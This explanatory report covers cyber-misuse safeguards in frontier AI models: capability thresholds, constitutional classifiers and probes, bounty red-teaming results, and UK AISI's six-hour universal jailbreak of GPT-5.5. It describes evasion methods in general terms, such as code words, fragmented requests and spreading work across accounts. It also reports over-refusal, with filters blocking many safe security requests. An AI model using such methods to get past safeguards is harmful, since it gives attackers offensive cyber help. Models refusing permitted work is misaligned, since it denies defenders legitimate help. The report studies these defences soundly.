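# Cyber-misuse safeguards in frontier AI models and disputes over how general a jailbreak is

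## Dual-use cyber abilities, safeguards and what makes a jailbreak general

Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, can find security flaws in software and write code that attacks them. Their developers add safeguards to keep people from using the models for harm, and some of these block requests about computer security. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. People share jailbreaks in papers, code repositories and online forums, and they vary widely in severity. One may extract advice that any textbook contains, while another may turn a public chatbot into a capable assistant for breaking into computer systems. The industry had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak's severity in June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after learning of one, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts.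 Severity is hard to judge partly because people call a jailbreak "general" or "universal" for several unrelated reasons.

### One flaw, two purposes

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to break its security. For example, an online shop might put the order number at the end of each order page's web address. If the programmer forgot to make the server check that an order belongs to the customer requesting it, a customer could change the number and see someone else's order, including their home address. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability, such as a short script that goes through the order numbers and saves every home address. A proof of concept is an exploit that only shows the flaw is real, for instance by using one test account to open an order placed by another. A patch is the correction, which in this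 case might be a single added line of code.

If someone pastes the code of that page into a chat with an AI model and asks for any security flaws, the prompt could be the same whether it came from the shop's engineer or from a thief who knew that the shop runs on open-source software, which anyone can download and read. Both need the same work from the model, and the prompt doesn't show what either will do with the answer. A request for a proof of concept doesn't distinguish them either, since the engineer also wants one to confirm the flaw and later to check that the patch closes it. The patch itself helps both of them because it shows where the flaw was. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build exploits from a public vulnerability report or from a patch.

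Cyber skills are dual use, meaning that the same skill serves defenders and attackers. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) treats the use of language models for cybersecurity as inherently dual use. Legitimate work is distinguished by who is doing it and with whose permission. A model has little of this context and must rely on the user's word for much of the rest. The Forum therefore calls malicious intent very difficult to detect in this field, and suggests looking beyond the wording to clues such as the kind of target and whether the help would remove a real obstacle to an attack.

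Most security work is legitimate, so developers have to decide which parts of it to block. Blocking everything that looks like security work would be simple, but it would deprive defenders of help they badly want. Security professionals have long held that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities does more good than harm, since defenders learn what to fix.

### When a model needs safeguards

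Most large developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to handle severe risks. These frameworks specify in advance which abilities call for extra protection, mainly through capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do that could enable serious harm if the developer added no safeguards. The developer tests the model and strengthens its protections if the model has reached the threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such frameworks. Nine contain capability thresholds, and cyber offence is among the three threats that the policies most often address.

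A company could instead base its threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but tracks danger poorly, or on the estimated risk itself, which is what matters but is hard to estimate. Capability thresholds fall between the two, and the Frontier Model Forum found its members converging on two of them for cyber. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can run an attack from start to finish without a human. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days, which are vulnerabilities the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't patched, as a major marker.

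Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI describes High cyber capability as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical cyber capability as the ability to find and build zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

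OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026. In August it announced that it could not rule out Critical for a coming model, Astra, and that uncertainty was enough for it to pause internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the company had concluded Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence included an expert-led test in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack that ran commands on the host computer.

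Thresholds are less stable than this sequence suggests, because companies rewrite them. The Forum's February table lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic, but the threshold table in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has no row for cyber. Anthropic still puts cyber safeguards on its models, so a company can have them without a formal threshold. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

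Developers' safety frameworks are also loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often rested on unmeasurable terms such as "severe" or "acceptable". These scores rate documents and may not match what the companies do in practice. But the Forum concedes that "significant", a term its members often use, has a similar problem. It would like a consensus on what counts as significant uplift, meaning the capability an attacker gains beyond what existing tools provide. Developers will have trouble agreeing how much uplift makes a jailbreak dangerous if they have not agreed on this for the models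 themselves.

### Four layers and two kinds of error

Once a developer decides that a model needs protection, it combines several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. This approach is called defence in depth, and in cyber it has four main layers.

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself on examples of good answers and refusals, then reinforces the responses that human or AI graders prefer, until the model explains a class of attack but declines to write the attack. This training changes the model's behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place, so an unusual prompt may still bring it out.

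A safety classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the main model, that reads a request or an answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. Some developers build a related detector called a probe, which uses the main model's internal signals instead of its text. An attacker may try to evade these safeguards by splitting a harmful task into steps that each look innocent, or by spreading the steps over several accounts.

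Under trusted access, developers place fewer restrictions on users whose identity and purpose they have checked. These checks supply some of the context that a prompt lacks, but credentials can be false, people change jobs, and small organisations may not pass the vetting. Developers can also place more restrictions on some users. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

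Monitoring tracks patterns of use over time, often after the event. It can detect a user who asks many innocent-looking questions that together add up to an attack. However, human review is slow, and a security researcher's activity can look much like a criminal's.

Each of these layers can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. Because most security work is legitimate, even a low error rate produces many false positives. If 10 out of 10,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 9 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block about 100 harmless requests. If the developer makes the classifier stricter to catch the tenth, it will also block more of engineers' legitimate work. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including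 some that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity.

Some developers deliberately set the classifier to block a band of probably harmless requests as well, called the safety margin. A prompt can therefore bypass the safeguard without obtaining anything harmful, if it only unblocks requests within that margin. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and distinguishes it from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unblocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

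### What "general" can mean

A jailbreak is usually called universal if it is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests on one model, whereas a narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. Researchers choose how wide that range must be. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models for the research organisation FAR.AI and counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas of misuse, including cyber. A technique can count as universal under that rule while failing completely in the other four areas, so readers who take "universal" to mean that it works on every kind of request will overestimate it.

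A jailbreak's breadth across targets is separate from its breadth across tasks. A technique that unblocks only one kind of request, such as finding flaws in code, might work for one program or for any program the attacker supplies. In the second case, the technique is limited to one task but works on a very wide range of targets. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks groups targets, tasks and types of attack under the single heading of breadth. That is reasonable for a summary score, but it can hide which kind of breadth a finding has.

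Transfer means that a technique also works on models other than the one it was found on. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites early results in which an automated system crafted prompts against two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The same prompts succeeded more than 45% of the time on the larger Claude-1 and GPT-4, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. An attacker could therefore develop prompts on a model that nobody was monitoring. Those targets are several generations old, and developers now patch prompts that circulate widely. For that reason, Timm and colleagues mostly adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them. By their account, the underlying mechanism carries over in new wording. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a jailbreak transfers because one is testing the exact prompt and the other is testing the mechanism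 behind it.

Jailbreaks also differ in reproducibility, meaning how easily other people can repeat them. Timm and colleagues estimated the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by automated random search, and it differed between models by more than a hundredfold. But repeating a jailbreak can take a very different amount of effort from finding it. One that took specialists months to discover may take a stranger a minute to paste once it is published, while another may require skilled prompting and many retries even with full instructions.

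People often confuse transfer with a fifth fact, that other models give the same output without a bypass. If a second model answers the plain request, the technique has not transferred to it, because there was nothing to bypass. The second model's answer is relevant to capability gain, because it shows that the attacker could have had the same help elsewhere. Anthropic relied on this point in the June 2026 dispute, reporting that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. This is a good argument about the outputs it covers, but finding out what else the technique might unblock requires trying it on other requests.

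Capability gain depends partly on how much of a model's ability survives the jailbreak. Researchers call the proportion lost the jailbreak tax. If a model without safety training solves 50 test problems and the jailbroken model solves 40, the tax is 20%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of eight attacks in which the tax ranged from almost nothing to over 90%. In its own tests, the tax shrank substantially as models became more capable, so developers can no longer count on a jailbreak making a frontier model much less capable.

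How much a jailbreak helps an attacker also depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell that month, when by assumption no other tool could, would have helped an attacker a great deal. The same output today would not help, because every scanner detects the flaw.

### A simple notation

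A few symbols help to keep these measures apart. They are an improvised shorthand and not standard in the field.

- **Breadth**, $B$, is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a technique unblocks on one model.
- **Transfer**, $T$, is the share of other tested models on which the technique unblocks those same requests. Only models that refuse the plain requests belong in the count.
- **Capability gain**, $G$, is the jailbroken model's ability minus that of the best freely available alternative, $G = A_{\text{jailbroken}} - A_{\text{free}}$, with ability measured as the share of relevant test tasks completed.

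The quality of $B$ depends on the set of requests used to calculate it, and it weights each request equally even though one may matter far more than the rest. Breadth over targets needs to be measured separately, by counting programs instead of requests. Reproducibility is better expressed in money or hours.

Suppose testers have 200 harmful cyber requests and six models, each from a different company. All six models refuse every request when asked plainly. Someone has found two jailbreak techniques that work on the first model, and the testers try both on the other five. To measure capability gain, they set 50 tasks of the kind each technique unblocks.

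| | Technique P | Technique Q |
|---|---|---|
| Requests unblocked on the first model | 4 of 200, $B = 0.02$ | 170 of 200, $B = 0.85$ |
| Other models where it works | 4 of 5, $T = 0.8$ | 0 of 5, $T = 0$ |
| Tasks completed by the jailbroken model | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Tasks completed by the best free alternative | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Capability gain | $G = 0$ | $G = 0.4$ |

P would get more press attention because it defeats the safeguards of five out of six leading models, and it creates more work because five companies have to repair something. But it only helps with routine flaws that a free tool finds just as often. Q gives its holder most of a frontier model's offensive ability, well beyond anything they could download, though it affects only one product and would look like a local problem in any comparison across companies. If somebody then releases a free model that completes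 30 of Q's 50 tasks, $G$ immediately drops to zero, while $B$ and $T$ don't change.

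## Constitutional classifiers and the search for universal jailbreaks

Measuring a jailbreak's breadth requires choosing a fixed set of harmful requests and deciding what counts as answering them. Anthropic did both while testing constitutional classifiers, its method for building safety classifiers from a written list of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) presented the first version, and a second followed in January 2026. Both guard Anthropic's Claude models against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

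Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because they thought someone trying to make a weapon without scientific training would need detailed help with many separate steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that worked on only one question would leave that person stuck on the next.

### From a list of rules to a filter

The developers first write the list, which Anthropic calls a constitution, describing in ordinary language what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the permitted side includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden side includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's public summary of the method, gives the example of allowing mustard but not mustard gas. The list needs a permitted side because a classifier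 trained only on forbidden examples would tend to block chemistry in general.

A classifier needs many labelled examples, and a language model writes most of them. The developers use a version of Claude not trained to refuse. It writes questions covering every item on the list, then answers them, and another model discards any accidental refusals. Software then produces variants of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it or rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers also add harmless questions from contractors to reduce false positives.

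They use this material to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's prompt, and the output classifier checks the answer as the main model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Users can therefore still watch a harmless answer appear word by word.

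The two classifiers compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, an attacker might ask the model to reply in a secret code that the output classifier can't interpret, so the developers train the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up such a code. When a new danger appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new training data, which made the method look easy to extend to other fields, including cyber.

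### Making "universal" measurable

Sharma and colleagues counted a jailbreak as universal only if it reliably obtained detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They tested for this with ten questions about weapons. For each question, a model without safeguards wrote several answers, and another model compiled the key points into a rubric. A grading model then counted how many of those points a jailbroken answer contained.

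An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average on that question. A jailbreak was universal if a single technique produced passing answers to all ten questions. Tests of the second version used eight questions and added a lesser grade, the high-risk vulnerability, for any attack that produced passing answers to more than five. In the notation of the previous section, a universal jailbreak has $B = 1$ and a high-risk vulnerability has $B \geq 0.75$, both measured on only eight requests.

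In the first round of tests, more than 30 reports passed on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. Nine of the 113 reports passed on more than six questions when the graders required half as much detail as an unguarded model would give, but none passed on more than five when the graders required the full amount.

The rubric also rewards some answers that would be of little use to an attacker. The most successful testers reworded questions until they seemed innocent, or obtained very long answers that collected points through volume. Sharma and colleagues believed many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than an unguarded model's. They also acknowledged that the grading did not always separate harmless background knowledge from information someone could act on, which could produce errors in either direction.

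### The first version under attack

Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a prototype of the classifiers. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. No report passed on all ten questions. One had seemed to pass until Anthropic found a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

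The classifiers provided most of the protection. On a sample of the testers' prompts, refusal training reduced the success rate only from about 16% to 14%. Adding an input classifier cut it to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The success rate was low even for a model with no safeguards because testers had often changed a question's meaning to get it past the filter, so the answers no longer matched the rubric.

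However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built an updated version with smaller classifiers and a list covering only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it lowered the success rate of jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Running the model with it took 23.7% more computation. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not statistically significant.

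In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by constitutional classifiers online for a week and challenged the public to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent a combined total of roughly 3,700 hours trying. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal. It called another borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the technique for several questions.

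### A second version with a cheaper first check

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in the first version, in which each classifier checked only one side of the conversation. Attackers could hide a harmful question in fragments across a long, innocent text, or have the model answer in code words. An answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless unless it is read with the prompt that gave the phrase its other meaning. Two of these attacks also made the model less capable, lowering Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between the two scores suggested that attackers could find methods that reduce performance less.

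The team replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then checks the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. This made code words and reassembled fragments easier to detect, but it took 50% more compute to run because a larger model now had to check the answers.

To reduce compute, the team put a small classifier in front of the exchange classifier. The small classifier screened all traffic and passed on the roughly 10% that looked suspicious. Many false alarms were acceptable at this stage because the more accurate exchange classifier decided whether to refuse. Together with other engineering improvements, this two-stage cascade reduced compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used alone.

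The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe. As Claude processes text, it produces a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activations at token $t$, $w$ is the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations to write its answer, so the only extra computation is this small sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on one open model would use about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

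The team trained the probe on exchanges labelled harmful or harmless only as a whole, but harmful exchanges often open harmlessly. To avoid penalising the probe for rating those openings as harmless, the training gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest probe scores. The team also averaged scores over 16 tokens to keep one odd word from stopping an answer.

In use, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two raw scores:

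$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The final decision still uses the probe's output because the probe tends to make different mistakes from the classifier. The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results for each stage of the work, including their rebuilt copy of the first version.

| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Refusals on real traffic |
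|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs much less to run, with an overhead that Anthropic put at roughly 1% of the cost of running the model. Anthropic also announced an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05% on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The drop is only about a third when measured against the rebuilt first version, which refused 0.073% of real traffic.

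The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because it rests on small counts. At the first version's rate, 198,000 queries would have revealed about four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one could partly be luck. The test conditions also changed, since the systems guarded three different Claude models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and altered the rewards before testing the cascade.

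### What hours of testing prove

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, and the one high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to discover. These figures are good evidence that somebody who tries for an evening will fail, but weaker evidence that a determined attacker will, partly because the total combines many people's work. Testers reported that the four universal jailbreaks they found for the rebuilt first version took an average of 27 hours each. The only one found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

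Finding no universal jailbreaks also does not rule out a fairly high rate of discovery. If testers find them at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of finding none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls below 5% only when $\lambda$ is greater than about $3/T$. Finding none in 1,736 hours is therefore still compatible with a rate of one per 580 hours of work, which four people working full time could complete in about a month.

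The calculation also assumes that future attackers resemble the testers, an assumption that failed badly for the two-stage cascade. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for it, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Human hours no longer measure effort well when software does the searching. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, from May, found that the strongest jailbreak reduced Claude Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2% at its highest reasoning setting.

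Some features of the tests made the attackers' job easier than in practice. In the public demo, an automated grader told participants whether their answers passed, while a real attacker would have to attempt the chemistry to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses. On the other hand, the first bounty paid out for answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, which gave testers little reason to develop a stronger attack.

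The number of hours it takes to jailbreak a system should also be reported with the system's refusal rate, because a system that refused every request could never be jailbroken. The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of testing refused almost half of ordinary traffic. Comparing hours between companies is even harder, because a figure such as the six hours reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depends on the testers' skill, access and questions as well as on the safeguards.

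### Why cyber is harder

The case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks is strongest when an attacker needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this by modeling an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers to all the steps of a ten-step process is then $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. In cyber, a single working exploit may be enough to do serious damage. The attacker can also test it on a private copy of the software and ask again if it fails, which removes much of the uncertainty an amateur chemist would face. A jailbreak that falls well short of universal can therefore matter more in cyber.

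The larger difficulty is the overlap between forbidden and everyday requests. Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so the overall refusal rate can be low even if the rate is higher for people who work on subjects close to the forbidden one. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions. In cyber, the overlap is with programming. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes against cyber misuse, and noted in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that harmful prompts somewhat resemble even ordinary coding requests.

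Their work shows that the technical method carries over. A probe that passed about 8% of cases to a language model made fewer errors than the language model alone, and Google has deployed such probes in Gemini. But the team's techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence.

Biology has some of the same overlap. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting many false positives so that it could offer the model to everyone else. A developer could hardly do the same with programming, which accounts for much of these models' use. For cyber, Anthropic instead sorted requests into four categories and set a wide safety margin.

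Writing the constitution is also harder because small additions can make a request dangerous. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which contributes little to an attack. Asking it to write exploits for whatever it finds contributes much more, and asking it to find targets and run the exploits automates most of the attack.

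The rules also cannot rely on the user's stated purpose. Linder and colleagues tested two requests to copy what appeared to be password files from cloud storage and then erase the access logs. Three frontier models refused one request and complied with the other, though only the opening words differed. The team therefore recommends judging a request by its technical content, weighing how much an answer would advance an attack against how much it would help defenders and how often defenders would make such requests. The team acknowledges that experts can disagree on these ratings.

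In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) measured how well current systems distinguish safe cyber assistance from risky assistance. They gave ten models 430 tasks built on vulnerable software, each with three parts: explain a flaw, write a proof of concept and write a full exploit. Some proofs of concept only crash a program, while others need only a small change to become an attack, so three security experts rated how much work each would leave for an attacker. The team counted explanations and the weaker proofs of concept as safe, and everything else as risky. Any two experts disagreed on whether a proof of concept was safe more than one time in six, so even a carefully written constitution would leave many cases open to dispute.

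Of the seven closed models, which users can reach only through a company's own service, five refused every risky request. These five also refused 28% to 62% of the safe requests, including every one for a weak proof of concept. Companies' content filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so these results mostly reflect the filters around the models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the five, at 0.724 on a scale where perfect sorting scores 1. A simple rule that allowed every request for an explanation and refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit would have scored 0.733.

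## GPT-5.5 and the universal jailbreak found in six hours

A filter that checks only the request will keep misclassifying dual-use work, so OpenAI also tries to consider who the user is. It blocks the most dangerous kinds of cyber help for the general public and restores some of them for vetted users. In December 2025, the company warned that its coming models would probably pose a high cyber risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first to be rated High, in February 2026. GPT-5.4 came next, then GPT-5.5 in late April. An Instant model first received the rating in early May, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

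### Who gets what from GPT-5.5

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that clearly enable unauthorised or destructive acts, such as deploying malware or stealing passwords. It also tried to reduce unnecessary refusals, which may have made the model somewhat less safe. On difficult cases drawn largely from real use, GPT-5.5 followed OpenAI's policy 92.8% of the time, down from 96.4% for GPT-5.4.

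A two-stage monitor checks conversations as they happen. First, a fast classifier detects whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reasons about which category of cyber threat the response falls into, and blocks it if that category is high-risk. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI extended the blocking to autonomous, large-scale vulnerability research and to building exploits that chain several steps together. Defenders value both kinds of work, but OpenAI did not want to offer them to everyone.

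Accounts that repeatedly set off the monitor go to automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or ban the user. The company calls this a coarse tool because the monitors may also flag valuable defensive work.

Verified defenders can get around these blocks through Trusted Access for Cyber. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access and illustrated them with a publicly known vulnerability in React, a toolkit for building websites. Asked for a proof of concept, GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards declined and offered a version scanner and other defensive tools. With trusted access, the same model wrote a working exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it on, but declined to attack a live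 website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, built the tool for live targets and ran it successfully on a test server.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. Most of the ability was therefore already in GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, but refusals and the monitor restricted access to it. A broad enough jailbreak could give an unvetted user much of what OpenAI was reserving for vetted specialists.

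### What UK AISI found GPT-5.5 could do

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability and safeguards in April 2026. It compared the model's hacking ability with that of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only about 40 organisations could use. Those organisations included the 12 members of Project Glasswing, a programme through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive security.

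The first test used 95 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver must break a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. On the hardest level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That gap is within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 had scored 52.4%.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The model started without any passwords and had to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database, which UK AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. No other model had finished. With so few attempts, the results are weak evidence about which model is better, since two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. OpenAI's launch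 document gave slightly lower figures from UK AISI, 66.7% on the expert tasks and one completed attack in ten.

The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result applies best to poorly protected companies. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.5 spent days researching hardened software such as browsers and found credible flaws, but it never produced a complete working attack. Even so, Irregular, a security lab that tested the model for OpenAI, concluded that it would significantly help a novice or moderately skilled attacker.

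Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* recalled Anthropic's prediction that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with cyber abilities like those of Mythos, but OpenAI took a few weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw these abilities as a by-product of general progress in programming, reasoning and working independently, which would make them hard for any one company to contain. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

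### What six hours of red-teaming established

For the safeguards test, OpenAI gave UK AISI a set of malicious cyber queries that the safeguards were supposed to block. In six hours, the institute's experts developed a jailbreak that obtained prohibited content on every query. It also worked in agentic settings, where the model uses tools over many steps.

This is strong evidence that the jailbreak was broad on one model, with $B = 1$ on the supplied set in the notation used earlier. OpenAI chose the queries, so the testers can't be accused of picking easy ones or of merely unblocking harmless requests in a safety margin. The agentic result also matters because an attacker would want the model to carry out work, not only describe it.

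The six-hour figure is less precise. If experts find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, a single discovery after six hours is compatible with an average search time of anywhere from under two hours to about 240 hours. The time also depends on what the testers had access to. In an earlier test of biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, a version of the model with some guardrails removed, and the private reasoning of the monitors. A criminal would have none of this and might lose several accounts while trying, but could keep trying for weeks.

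The published results do not show whether the technique worked on other companies' models. They also do not show how much the jailbreak added to an attacker's capabilities, because the institute tested GPT-5.5's abilities separately. The gain could have been large, because the only model of similar strength was closed to the public. But the security writer Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model found vulnerabilities just as well when the user gave it more guidance. If the same is true of building exploits, a jailbroken GPT-5.5 would have saved attackers effort more than it gave them new abilities.

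It is also unclear how well the jailbreak worked on the public version. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times afterwards, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final setup because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration fault. OpenAI reported that the final setup blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from a separate campaign by outside red-teamers. That shows it could stop those known attacks, but it doesn't replace a retest by the people who broke the earlier version.

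### Why GPT-5.5 stayed available

OpenAI did not recall GPT-5.5, and neither The Decoder nor Axios reported any official asking it to. Axios' article on UK AISI's tests did not mention the jailbreak. The institute had found the jailbreak in testing before the launch, so OpenAI knew about it when deciding whether to release the model.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that advises the leadership, concluded that GPT-5.5's safeguards met the company's standard for releasing a High model. A model with a universal jailbreak does not automatically fail that standard, because OpenAI also relies on account bans and other layers to stop an attacker. If it did, companies might have had few models to release, since the UK government had already announced, with the institute's first trends report, that every system tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass.

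OpenAI also argued that defensive tools should be widely available. It said advanced cyber capability was unlikely to stay within a few American labs for long, so holding back one model would delay defenders while attackers waited for the next one. This argument supports giving vetted defenders better tools, but it is a weaker defence of a public model whose safeguards had recently failed.

The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's extra caution with Mythos may have been unnecessary, or that the model's slow release might be due more to a shortage of computing power than to safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, judged that jailbreaking the new model was not trivial but anyone who cared enough would succeed.

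The White House had urged Anthropic, on national security grounds, not to widen access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios. OpenAI, meanwhile, was helping federal agencies sign up for its less restricted models. Officials may have been less worried about a model behind strict public filters than about one with few filters and a growing list of users, even though experts had just defeated the strict filters in six hours.

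### GPT-5.6 and a tenfold increase in blocking

The next series, GPT-5.6, came in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna. At the US government's request, OpenAI began with a limited preview for trusted partners in late June. It released the models more broadly on 9 July. UK AISI found that Sol, the largest, completed the 32-step network attack in 7 of 10 attempts, so a successful jailbreak would now give an attacker considerably more capability.

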